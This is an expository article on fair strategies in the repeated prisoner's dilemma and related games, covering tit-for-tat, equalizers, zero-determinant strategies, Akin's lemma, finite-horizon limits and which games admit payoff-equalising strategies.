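# Fair strategies in repeated games: how one player can equalise payoffs, and whether evolution and people favour it

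## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what counts as a fair strategy

In game theory, a fair strategy is a rule for playing a repeated game that makes the two players' average payoffs equal, whatever the other player does. The best-known example is tit-for-tat (TFT), in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Researchers have worked out most of the theory on the prisoner's dilemma, which biologists and economists use as a standard model of cooperation between self-interested parties.

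### One round and many rounds

In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the usual payoffs, with the row player's points first.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each payoff has a letter: R = 3 is the reward for mutual cooperation, P = 1 the punishment for mutual defection, T = 5 the temptation to defect against a cooperator, and S = 0 the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating against a defector. Defection earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S create the same dilemma. Most definitions also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns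 exploiting each other. In the example, taking turns gives each player an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

A simpler version is the donation game, in which each player can give the other a benefit b at a cost c to themselves, with b larger than c. Then R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c, whatever the other player does. In the 3, 0, 5, 1 game, the reduction is 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

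Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the dilemma around 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and had colleagues play it repeatedly. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) recount in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* that the colleagues seemed to grow more cooperative as they played. The mathematician John Nash objected that this did not test the prisoner's dilemma, because the subjects had been playing a different game, the repeated one. In a repeated game, a player can respond to a defection in one round by defecting in the next, and this changes which choices are in a player's interest.

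Theorists describe the length of a repeated game by a continuation probability, written δ: after each round, another follows with probability δ. With δ = 0.99 the game lasts 100 rounds on average. A player's long-run payoff is the average per round, and for δ below 1 the formula is

π = (1 − δ)(π₀ + δπ₁ + δ²π₂ + …),

where π₀ is the expected payoff in the first round, π₁ in the second, and so on. Each round counts in proportion to the chance that it takes place. Setting δ = 1 gives the infinitely repeated game, in which the long-run payoff is the value that the average over the first N rounds approaches as N grows. Occasionally the average never settles. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give the example of two players who cooperate for 10 rounds, defect for the next 100, cooperate for the next 1,000, and carry on like that.

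### Writing a strategy down

A strategy for the repeated game can draw on everything that has happened so far, which makes the set of possible strategies enormous. Much of the theory therefore works with memory-one strategies, which look only at the previous round. Apart from the first move, four numbers describe such a strategy completely:

(p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD).

Each is the probability of cooperating after one of the four possible outcomes, with the player's own move written first, so p_CD applies after a round in which the player cooperated and the opponent defected. Unconditional defection is (0, 0, 0, 0) and unconditional cooperation is (1, 1, 1, 1). TFT is (1, 0, 1, 0) because it copies the opponent's last move. Another much-studied rule, win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), is (1, 0, 0, 1) because it repeats the player's last move if that move earned R or T and changes it if it earned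 S or P.

Restricting strategies to one round of memory is less limiting than it seems. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a longer memory gives no advantage against a player with a short one. For any long-memory strategy the opponent might use, some short-memory strategy would have produced the same scores against that player. A result about what a memory-one player can enforce therefore also holds against opponents who remember more rounds.

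### Tit-for-tat at work

The table follows a TFT player for six rounds against three opponents.

| Opponent | TFT player's points | Total | Opponent's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 |
| Always cooperates | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 18 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 18 |
| Alternates, starting with cooperation | 3, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0 | 13 | 3, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5 | 18 |

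The unconditional defector takes a 5-point lead in the first round and never extends it. After 200 rounds, TFT has 199 points and the defector has 204, or 0.995 and 1.02 points per round, and the difference in averages keeps shrinking as play continues. The alternating opponent takes a 5-point lead, loses it in the next round, and then takes it again. No opponent can get more than T − S = 5 points ahead, because after being exploited TFT defects until the opponent cooperates, and that cooperation against a defection erases the lead.

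Few strategies have this property, and WSLS lacks it. A WSLS player who meets an unconditional defector loses the first round and switches to defection. That earns only P, which the player also counts as a loss, so they switch back to cooperation and the cycle repeats. On average, the WSLS player gets 0.5 points a round and the defector gets 3. Two WSLS players do cooperate with each other, however, so someone who saw only that match would think WSLS was as fair as TFT.

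A strategy is therefore defined as fair if its user's long-run payoff equals the opponent's no matter how the opponent plays. With more than two players, *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma* (Nakamura and Ueda, 2026) requires the user's payoff to equal the average of the others'. Exact equality also requires an endless game. In *Partners or rivals?*, Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015) showed that when δ is below 1, only approximately fair strategies exist. For example, the unconditional defector gains 5 points in the first round that the other player never recovers, and in a game of finite expected length this adds 5(1 − δ) to the average gap. At δ = 0.99 this is 0.05 points per round, small enough to ignore for many purposes.

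### Two things a fair strategy is not

The strategy most easily confused with a fair one is the equalizer, which Boerlijst and colleagues introduced in their 1997 paper, "Equal Pay for all Prisoners". An equalizer fixes the opponent's long-run payoff at a number its user has chosen, so every possible opponent earns the same. The user's own payoff can take almost any value. The "equal pay" in the title is therefore among possible opponents, not between the two players in a match.

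Boerlijst and colleagues gave the recipe. To hold the opponent at a payoff π between 1 and 3, play

(1 − (R − π)a, 1 − (T − π)a, (π − S)a, (π − P)a),

where a is a positive number small enough to keep all four entries between 0 and 1. With π = 2 and a = 1/3 this comes to (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3). Working out the long-run averages for the same three opponents as before gives the following.

| Opponent | TFT: own payoff, opponent's payoff | Equalizer set at 2: own payoff, opponent's payoff |
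|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1, 1 | 0.75, 2 |
| Always cooperates | 3, 3 | 3.67, 2 |
| Alternates | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.56, 2 |

The equalizer's opponent always gets 2, while its user gets anything from less than 1 to nearly 4. On a graph with the user's payoff on the horizontal axis and the opponent's on the vertical axis, the equalizer's results lie on a horizontal line and TFT's lie on the diagonal.

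The literature does not always distinguish equalizers from fair strategies. Engel and Feigel (2017), in the abstract of *Single Equalizer Strategy with no Information Transfer for Conflict Escalation*, a study of fights between male spiders, say that equalizers "force the payoffs of the opponents to be equal". In a two-person game, most readers will take "the opponents" to mean the two contestants, which would make the strategy fair. The paper's equations instead impose the other condition, that everyone who plays against the equalizer earns the same constant amount. More recent work uses the 1997 meaning. *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games* (2025), for instance, looks for an equalizer in matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the two ideas coincide there, because tossing a fair coin every round holds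 the opponent to an average of zero, which leaves zero for oneself.

"Fair" also has an older use in the study of bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A fair offer is roughly half. The sum is fixed, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the total depends on the players' moves: 6 points a round if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. A fair strategy also works without the other player's consent, which an even split in the ultimatum game requires. Press and Dyson compare a player who holds out for more than an equal payoff to someone making a lopsided ultimatum offer.

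### In what sense equal payoffs are fair

Calling equal payoffs fair is a convention based on the symmetry of the game. Both players have the same two moves and the same payoff rules, so neither has a stronger claim to a higher payoff. Equality is therefore a reasonable proxy for fairness.

Equal payoffs are a more doubtful stand-in for fairness when the game is not symmetric. Suppose Ann and Ben play a donation game in which every gift is worth 3 to the person who receives it, but giving costs Ann 1 and Ben 2. If Ann plays TFT, the two will give equally often, and under full cooperation Ann earns 2 a round and Ben 1. To even out their earnings, Ben would have to give four times for every five times that Ann does. Some people would call equal giving fair and others equal earnings. The formal definition requires equal earnings, but TFT produces equal giving. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma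 the two standards agree, because players who cooperate equally often also earn the same. They can disagree even when the differences between the players cancel out over time. Nakamura and Ueda studied such a game, which alternates between two payoff tables that each treat the players differently. They proved that TFT does not always equalise payoffs there, and that for some payoffs no strategy of the kind they studied does.

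Equality also doesn't depend on how much the players get. The TFT column above contains 1 and 1, 2.5 and 2.5, and 3 and 3, all of which count as equally fair. William Press noted in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an exchange on the website Edge, that TFT guarantees both players the same score but not the highest one. Two players who defect against each other forever are fair to each other in this sense, though both would do better if they cooperated.

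### From Axelrod's tournaments to a larger family

TFT became famous through two tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Around 1980, he invited people to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and played them all against one another. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second 63. TFT, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the shortest program in the first tournament and had the highest average score in both. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code of the 63 entries running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. TFT came first in about 63% of the repetitions, with an average of 2.88 points per round. A more elaborate relative of TFT by Otto Borufsen won another 31%, so a different program might well have won Axelrod's single run.

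TFT won by average score across all its matches, but as Hilbe and colleagues point out, it did not win a single match. A TFT player can never finish a match ahead of the opponent. TFT came first because so many of its matches went well for both sides, and the other entrants helped a great deal by being cooperative. Knight and colleagues measured an average cooperation rate of 75%, and note that many entrants to the second tournament knew how the first had ended and designed programs that would get along with TFT. The result also depended on which strategies were entered. A more patient rule, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all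 kinds of them. The tournaments are therefore decent evidence that reciprocity succeeds among cooperative players, but rather weak evidence that it succeeds because it equalises payoffs.

For three decades TFT looked like a special case. Then Press, a computational scientist, set out to search by computer for stable memory-one strategies, and, as he told the Edge exchange, his program kept crashing. It crashed whenever it reached a strategy that left the opponent with no influence over the opponent's own score. These were equalizers, which Press had run into without knowing the 1997 work. He showed the problem to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who sent back the general result a day later. A memory-one player can choose among many strategies that force a relation of the form

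απ_X + βπ_Y + γ = 0

between the player's own long-run payoff π_X and the opponent's payoff π_Y, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson named them zero-determinant (ZD) strategies, after a determinant in the derivation that becomes zero. Setting α = 0 gives the equalizers. Setting β = −α and γ = 0 gives π_X = π_Y, and TFT is one of the strategies that achieve it. Other choices tilt the line, so that an extortionate player takes the larger part of any gain over mutual defection and a generous one bears the larger part of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. Before 2012, with only TFT to go by, it would have been natural to suppose that a player who ties the two scores together must tie them evenly. The algebra allows a great many uneven ties as well, and it gives a player no reason to prefer the even one.

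## How one player can force equal payoffs

Of all the ways to tie two scores together, the even tie is the easiest to understand, because in the prisoner's dilemma it comes down to counting cooperative moves. Two players who make the same move earn the same. If they make different moves, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S, a difference of 5 points in the running example. Rounds of mutual cooperation add one to both players' counts of cooperative moves, so the player who was exploited more often is also the player who cooperated more often, by the same number of rounds. In long-run averages,

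π_X − π_Y = (T − S)(c_Y − c_X),

where c_X and c_Y are the shares of rounds in which each player cooperates. The mathematician Ethan Akin, in *The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proves a version of this identity before anything else. If one player cooperates in 60 rounds out of 100 and the other in 50, the less cooperative player finishes 50 points ahead, and the order of the moves makes no difference.

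A player who wants equal payoffs therefore has to cooperate as often as the opponent does, which is possible without controlling the opponent. A TFT player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, so after any number of rounds, the number of times each has cooperated differs by at most one. TFT keeps these counts especially close, but a looser match also works.

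### Akin's lemma

Suppose player X uses a memory-one strategy (p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD) and the opponent Y plays in any way at all. Write v_CD(t) for the probability that X cooperates and Y defects in round t, and likewise for the other three outcomes. The probability that X cooperates in round t is then

x(t) = v_CC(t) + v_CD(t).

X's strategy gives the same probability for the next round:

x(t+1) = p_CC v_CC(t) + p_CD v_CD(t) + p_DC v_DC(t) + p_DD v_DD(t).

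Subtracting the first line from the second gives the change from one round to the next:

x(t+1) − x(t) = (p_CC − 1)v_CC(t) + (p_CD − 1)v_CD(t) + p_DC v_DC(t) + p_DD v_DD(t).

Now add up these changes over rounds 1 to N. On the left, x(2) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, as do x(3), x(4) and so on, and only x(N+1) − x(1) survives. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Both surviving terms are probabilities, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. Dividing by N makes it vanish as the game goes on, which leaves

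(p_CC − 1)v_CC + (p_CD − 1)v_CD + p_DC v_DC + p_DD v_DD = 0,

where v_CC and the rest are now long-run shares of rounds. In other words, the average of p − (1, 1, 0, 0) over the outcomes is zero. Game theorists call this Akin's lemma, although Akin credits the result and its proof to Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund.

Intuitively, the lemma holds because a player who has stopped cooperating must start again before they can stop a second time, so over a long game the numbers of stops and starts differ by at most one. The first two terms of the formula count stops and the last two count starts. Y's strategy does not appear in the formula, and the result holds even if Y remembers every round and knows exactly what X is doing.

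Every memory-one strategy enforces a relation of this kind, but the relation is often not useful. For WSLS, which is (1, 0, 0, 1), the lemma gives v_CD = v_DD, so rounds in which only the opponent defects are as common as rounds in which both players defect. This constrains the opponent but does not make the two payoffs equal, as the WSLS player's losses to an unconditional defector showed.

### The whole fair family

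To force equal payoffs, X needs a strategy for which the lemma's relation is the statement that the payoffs are equal. The difference between X's payoff and Y's, listed for the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, is (0, S − T, T − S, 0), or (0, −5, 5, 0) in the example. So X makes p − (1, 1, 0, 0) proportional to that list:

p − (1, 1, 0, 0) = (0, −k, k, 0).

The lemma then becomes k(v_DC − v_CD) = 0. Each player exploits the other equally often, and the payoffs are equal. Solving for p gives

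p = (1, 1 − k, k, 0).

The entries are probabilities, so k must be between 0 and 1. It also cannot be 0, because (1, 1, 0, 0) is the strategy of always repeating one's own last move, for which the lemma reduces to 0 = 0.

A player using one of these strategies copies the opponent's last move with probability k and otherwise repeats their own. TFT is the case k = 1. With k = 0.2 the strategy is (1, 0.8, 0.2, 0), and a player using it takes five rounds on average to react to a change in the opponent's behaviour. The table compares the two strategies, and each entry is the long-run payoff that each player receives.

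| Opponent | TFT (k = 1) | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Alternates | 2.5 | 2.28 |

Against the alternating opponent, both players cooperate half the time under either strategy. But the slower copier matches the opponent's move more often, which lowers both players' payoffs because a mixture of mutual cooperation and mutual defection yields 2 points on average, while taking turns yields 2.5. The value of k can therefore change the players' total payoff without ever changing how it is divided.

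No other memory-one strategy is fair. Against an unconditional cooperator, equal payoffs require X to cooperate in practically every round, so X must always cooperate after mutual cooperation (p_CC = 1). Against an unconditional defector, X must likewise always defect after mutual defection (p_DD = 0). The lemma then reduces to (1 − p_CD)v_CD = p_DC v_DC. Against an opponent who alternates, the shares v_CD and v_DC can be equal only if 1 − p_CD and p_DC have the same value, which is k.

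Chen, Wang and Fu (2022), in *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, worked out where this family sits among the other ZD strategies. With the running payoffs, every ZD strategy satisfies

p_DD = 1 − 3p_CC + 2(p_CD + p_DC),

which TFT does and WSLS does not. Three numbers therefore specify a ZD strategy, and one can plot it as a point in a cube. The strategies that enforce π_X − O = χ(π_Y − O) for a given baseline O lie on a flat sheet. O is the mutual-defection payoff for extortionate strategies and the mutual-cooperation payoff for generous ones. All the sheets meet along a single line, like pages at the spine of a book, and the line is the fair family. The algebra behind this is short: when χ = 1, O cancels from both sides. As χ falls towards 1, extortion and generosity both turn into fairness.

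### Equal in more than the average

Ueda (2020), in *Tit-for-Tat Strategy as a Deformed Zero-Determinant Strategy in Repeated Games*, proved that in the prisoner's dilemma TFT equalises the averages of the players' payoffs, their squared payoffs, their cubed payoffs and every higher power. Ueda concludes from this that both players have the same probability distribution of one-round payoffs, so neither player's payoffs vary more than the other's. For example, if the opponent gets 5 points in a tenth of all rounds, so does the TFT player.

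The result is weaker than it sounds, at least in this game, because it follows from equal average payoffs. Both players receive R together and P together, so only T and S could be unevenly distributed. X gets T in the DC rounds and Y gets it in the CD rounds. Equal averages require those rounds to be equally common, which makes the distributions equal too. This holds for every value of k, not just for TFT. The timing of the payoffs can still differ, since one player may collect a run of 5s long before the other does.

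To use a fair strategy, a player only needs to know that the game is symmetric, because the formula (1, 1 − k, k, 0) contains no payoffs. For the same reason, if the points are dollars and both players care less about each extra dollar than about the one before, a fair strategy still leaves them equally well off, provided they value money in the same way. An equalizer does depend on R, S, T and P, so a player who has those numbers wrong will generally miss the target.

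### Press and Dyson's determinant

Press and Dyson derived the same condition from the determinant that gave ZD strategies their name. When both players use memory-one strategies, the outcome of one round fixes the probabilities of each outcome in the next, and linear algebra gives the long-run payoffs. Press and Dyson expressed these payoffs in terms of the determinant of a four-by-four array. A determinant is a single number computed from a square array, and it equals zero whenever one column is a multiple of another. The array below follows the version in Chen and colleagues, where q stands for Y's probabilities, with Y's own move listed first.

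| Outcome | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p_CC q_CC − 1 | p_CC − 1 | q_CC − 1 | f_CC |
| CD | p_CD q_DC | p_CD − 1 | q_DC | f_CD |
| DC | p_DC q_CD | p_DC | q_CD − 1 | f_DC |
| DD | p_DD q_DD | p_DD | q_DD | f_DD |

X's long-run payoff is the determinant with R, S, T and P in the last column, divided by the determinant with 1s in that column. Any combination απ_X + βπ_Y + γ of the long-run payoffs can be found the same way, by putting the same combination of the one-round payoffs in the last column of the first determinant.

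Press and Dyson noticed that the second column contains only X's probabilities. If X chooses them so that column 2 is a multiple of column 4, the determinant is zero and so is the combination of payoffs, whatever probabilities Y chooses. Column 2 is again p − (1, 1, 0, 0), and filling column 4 with the payoff difference gives the same fair family.

The lemma is still a better tool for fair strategies than the determinant formula. The formula assumes that the opponent remembers only one round, so Press and Dyson needed a separate argument to cover other opponents. The formula also fails when its divisor is zero. When two TFT players meet, for example, every entry in column 1 is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The players still have well-defined payoffs in that match, but these depend on the opening moves, which the array doesn't include.

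### How far apart the scores can get

Equal long-run averages would still allow the gap in total points to grow forever, as long as it grew more slowly than the number of rounds. A player who is a thousand points behind after a million rounds has almost the same average as the opponent but might not feel fairly treated. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) rules out an ever-growing gap by keeping the leftover term that the lemma divides away.

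For a fair strategy the argument takes two lines. X's probability of cooperating changes from one round to the next by k(v_DC(t) − v_CD(t)), and X's expected lead over Y in round t is (T − S)(v_DC(t) − v_CD(t)). The lead is thus (T − S)/k times the change. Adding up over N rounds, the changes telescope as before:

expected total lead of X = ((T − S)/k) × (x(N+1) − x(1)).

The bracket on the right lies between −1 and 1, so the expected gap in total points is at most (T − S)/k, however many rounds are played. In the running example, this limit is 5 points for TFT, as already found, and 25 points for k = 0.2.

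Both losses reach their limit against an opponent who always defects. A player with k = 0.2 who opens with cooperation keeps cooperating for 1/k = 5 rounds on average before giving up. They lose 5 points in each of those rounds, so their expected loss is 25 points. A single match can turn out worse. There is about an 11% chance that the player still cooperates in round 11, which brings their loss to 55 points. TFT makes no random choices after the first move, so it never loses more than 5 points in a match.

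For TFT, the player's next move also reveals the difference in total score. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, give each of the TFT player's moves a fixed value, 0 for cooperation and S − T for defection, and show that the gap in any round equals the value of the player's current move minus the value of the next one. These differences also telescope, so a TFT player who opened with cooperation is exactly 5 points behind whenever they are about to defect and level whenever they are about to cooperate. The six-round matches in the previous section follow this rule.

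The bound also holds in games where the long-run averages never settle. Ueda gives the example of an opponent who alternates between cooperating and defecting, with each spell three times as long as the last. Against TFT, both players' averages rise to about 2.5 by the end of each long cooperative spell and fall to about 1.5 by the end of each spell of defection. Neither average has a long-run limit, but the two rise and fall together, and the players' totals never differ by more than 5 points.

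Ueda describes earlier derivations as depending on the existence of a limit. For the prisoner's dilemma, that gives too little credit to Akin, who uses the telescoping sum in the proof, remarks that it never exceeds 1 in size, and allows for averages that fail to converge. The 2026 paper adds a bound stated in payoffs and extends the result to every ZD strategy, including those for games with more moves and players. As a check, Ueda simulated the earlier equalizer, set at 2 points a round, against an opponent who moves at random. In theory, the opponent's expected total should stay within 3 points of twice the number of rounds, and the average total over a million simulated games did.

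### Why the first move still matters

In an endless game, the opening move doesn't affect whether a strategy is fair, but it can greatly affect what the players earn. Every fair strategy has p_CC = 1 and p_DD = 0, so two fair players who both cooperate in the first round cooperate forever and earn 3 points a round, while two who both defect in the first round defect forever and earn 1.

If one player opens with cooperation and the other with defection, the result depends on k. Akin points out that two TFT players then swap roles every round forever, averaging 2.5 points each per round. If either player has k strictly between 0 and 1, they eventually make the same move by chance, and both repeat that move from then on. When both use k = 0.2, a mismatched pair has a 16% chance each round of moving to mutual cooperation and the same chance of moving to mutual defection. This takes about three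 rounds on average, after which half of such matches settle at 3 points per player per round and half at 1.

All of these outcomes are equally fair, so the fairness condition alone gives a player no reason to open with cooperation. A mistaken move later in the game can have the same effect as a mismatched opening.

### Games that may end

X cannot guarantee exactly equal payoffs when δ is below 1, because the first round then has some weight in the payoffs. To equalise payoffs against every opponent, X would have to defect in every round against one who always defects and cooperate in every round with one who always cooperates. But X makes the first move before seeing anything the opponent does, so the probability of cooperating in that round, p_0, would have to be both 0 and 1. A strategy with a longer memory has the same problem, because there are no earlier moves to remember in the first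 round.

The shortfall is easy to calculate. Repeating the steps of the lemma with later rounds weighted by δ gives

π_Y − π_X = (T − S)(1 − δ)(p_0 − c_Y)/(1 − δ + δk),

where c_Y is the opponent's cooperation rate with the same weights. For TFT the denominator is 1 and p_0 = 1, so the TFT player never comes out ahead, and the (T − S)(1 − δ) lost to an unconditional defector (0.05 points per round at δ = 0.99) is the worst that can happen. With k = 0.2 the largest shortfall is 0.24.

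Changing the first move shifts the error without removing it. A TFT player who opens with defection never gets less than the other player and gets at most 0.05 more. One who tosses a coin for the first move gets within 0.025 of the other player's payoff, which is as close to fairness as copying can get at this δ. The coin toss is not worth using, though, because two players who both use it will often start with a mismatch or with mutual defection.

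A finite horizon restricts other ZD strategies less. Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, found that equalizers, extortionate strategies and generous strategies all become possible at the same threshold of δ, which is 0.5 in the running example, or two rounds on average. (At exactly 0.5 only an equalizer exists.) They also found that an extortionate player must defect in the first round and a generous player must cooperate. A fair player would have to do both, because extortionate payoff lines pass through the point where both players earn P, generous lines pass through the point where both earn R, and the fair line passes through both points.

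Once δ is above the threshold, the extortion factor χ can take any value at or above a minimum. Ichinose and Masuda showed that this minimum falls as δ rises and reaches 1 only in the limit of an endless game. At δ = 0.99 it is about 1.026, so a player who enforces an exact relation between the payoffs could gain 1.026 times as much over the mutual-defection payoff as the opponent does. When the opponent earns close to 3, the gap is about 0.05 points, much the same as TFT's worst case. The extortionate player's advantage is largest when the match goes well, whereas TFT falls furthest behind when the opponent is hostile.

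Dimou and McAvoy found the smallest δ at which a player can enforce a given χ, allowing strategies with any length of memory. Their formula holds for both extortionate and generous strategies, and the table applies it to the running example.

| χ | Smallest δ | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.778 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.857 | 7 |
| 1.1 | 0.963 | 27 |
| 1.01 | 0.996 | 252 |
| 1 (fair) | 1 | endless |

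They also proved that if a player can enforce a payoff relation with a long memory, the player can also enforce it by looking only at the opponent's last move and the probability with which they themselves had just planned to cooperate. There is therefore no point in looking for a cleverer fair strategy for finite games, at least for the prisoner's dilemma and other symmetric games in which no fixed way of playing already equalises the payoffs.

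The reason is that a fair player cannot always close an existing gap in payoffs. An extortionate player who has taken more than the intended share can always correct this by cooperating, since cooperation moves the balance in the opponent's favour whatever the opponent does. A fair player who is behind can defect to stop the gap from growing, but cannot close it if the opponent also defects. A fair player who is ahead can cooperate, but stays ahead if the opponent also cooperates. This matters because the game may stop after any round, leaving the payoffs unequal. The obstacle comes from the symmetry of the game, and Dimou and McAvoy found that in some asymmetric games a player can force exactly equal payoffs even when δ is below 1.

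## Which games allow a fair strategy

A player's lead in a round is their payoff minus the opponent's. In *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, Ueda (2022) proved a general condition that determines which games allow a fair ZD strategy. In an endless game, a player has one if and only if one of their actions gives a lead of zero or more whatever the opponent does, and a different action gives a lead of zero or less whatever the opponent does. The only exception is a game in which both players always earn the same, because there is no lead to control. The prisoner's dilemma meets the condition, since a player who defects never earns less than the opponent in that round and a player who cooperates never earns more.

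### A move for catching up and a move for falling back

In the proof, Ueda constructs a strategy that ranks the actions in three levels. The action that never trails is at the top, the action that never leads is at the bottom, and any others share the middle. After trailing in a round, the player moves up one level with a probability proportional to the deficit. After leading, they move down one level with a probability proportional to the lead. The move is certain when the gap is the largest the game allows, and after a tie the player repeats their last action. With only two actions there is no middle level, and in the prisoner's dilemma the strategy is TFT.

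Each point of lead thus moves the player down the ladder by a fixed amount on average, and each point of deficit moves them up by the same amount. The ladder has only three rungs, so by the telescoping argument from the previous section, the expected total lead cannot exceed twice the largest one-round lead, however long the game lasts.

The two actions are also necessary. For any fair ZD strategy, one can give each action a height such that the expected change in height after a round is proportional to the player's deficit in that round. The height cannot rise after the highest action, so that action must never leave the player behind, whatever the opponent does. Likewise, the lowest action must never put the player ahead.

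The condition holds in two other standard models of cooperation. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, worth 4 points to each, or each can catch a hare alone, worth 3. A player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A player who hunts hare never gets less than the other, and one who hunts stag never gets more. In the snowdrift game, or chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, they get 3 points each, and if neither does, they get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. A player who drives straight never gets less than the other, and one who swerves never gets more.

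Every symmetric game with two actions passes the test because players who choose the same action earn the same payoff, so the action that earns more when they choose differently never leaves a player behind the opponent. How much a player gives up by being fair depends on the game. In the game of chicken, a TFT player facing an opponent who always drives straight also drives straight and gets 0, although swerving would earn 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who matches an unconditional defector gives up nothing, because defection is already the best reply.

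Dimou and McAvoy note that most research on ZD strategies covers only games with two actions. With three actions, the condition can fail. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, no fair ZD strategy exists because every action loses to another.

Equal payoffs are still possible in rock-paper-scissors. Ueda (2022), in *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies*, points out that nobody can beat a player who picks each move at random with equal probability. That player cannot win on average either, so the long-run payoffs are equal. The strategy is not a ZD strategy, because it does not respond to the previous round.

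A player with unlimited memory could equalise payoffs in any symmetric two-player game. By the minimax theorem, whatever the opponent does, there is always a random mixture of actions that gives the player an expected payoff at least as high as the opponent's, and one that gives an expected payoff no higher. A player who keeps a running total can use the first mixture when behind and the second when ahead, and the gap per round then shrinks to zero. A game that fails Ueda's condition therefore has no fair ZD strategies but may still allow equal payoffs by other means.

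### When copying is enough

A player needs to know the payoffs to work out the probabilities on the ladder. A player can use TFT without knowing them, but copying the opponent equalises payoffs only in some games. Ueda (2021), in *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy*, showed that TFT is a fair ZD strategy in a symmetric two-player game if and only if the game is a potential game.

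A game is a potential game if a single function of the players' actions, called the potential, changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player who switches from cooperation to defection gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The potential can therefore be set at 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 when exactly one player defects, and 3 for mutual defection.

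This is simpler to state for symmetric two-player games. Each action has a fixed strength, and a player's lead in a round is the strength of their own action minus the strength of the opponent's. Against a TFT player, the leads therefore cancel as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, except for the opening and closing moves. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, concluded that an opponent's total lead can never exceed the largest one-round lead.

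They also proved that this guarantee fails in every symmetric game without a potential. If the TFT player gains when an opponent repeats a cycle of three actions, an opponent who repeats the same cycle in reverse makes the TFT player lose by the same amount. TFT therefore cannot be beaten only if every such cycle comes out even, and in that case the TFT player never wins either.

Ueda gives two three-action games that show how much the size of the leads matters. Both amount to rock-paper-scissors with a different result when rock meets scissors. In the table, the opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors in that order, and the winner takes 1 point from the loser except when rock meets scissors.

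| Rock against scissors | Fair ZD strategy exists | TFT player's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Rock wins 1 point (usual rules) | No | −1 |
| Tie | Yes | −2/3 |
| Scissors win 2 points | Yes | 0 |

If scissors win 2 points against rock, the three actions have strengths of 0, 1 and 2, and the game has a potential. If rock and scissors tie, the game has no potential. A player can still use the ladder, with paper as the middle rung, because scissors never lose and rock never wins. Against the cycling opponent, a player who starts with rock loses two rounds while climbing to scissors, then wins one, loses one and ties one of every three rounds.

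*Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) studies a more selective copier, who adopts the opponent's action only after earning less than the opponent. The idea came from an earlier experiment in which people played a market game against several computer programs. On average, they easily beat every program except one that copied whoever had done better in the previous round. To find out how general this result was, the paper considers the toughest possible opponent, who knows exactly how the copier will respond and plans ahead forever. Even this opponent can build an unlimited lead only if the game contains a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, where every action in a set loses to another in the set.

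Fair strategies and unbeatable copying are closely connected. In the paper on the existence condition, Ueda proved that every symmetric two-player game without such a cycle has a fair ZD strategy (again leaving aside games where payoffs are always equal). Some games with a cycle also have one. For example, Ueda adds two actions to rock-paper-scissors that tie with everything. The cycle remains, but the new actions satisfy the existence condition, so a player can keep the payoffs equal by, in effect, declining to play.

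Being unbeatable is weaker than being fair, because an unbeatable player can outscore the opponent. A selective copier who opens with defection against an unconditional cooperator keeps defecting and earns 5 points a round to the opponent's 0. A TFT player in the same position starts cooperating in the second round.

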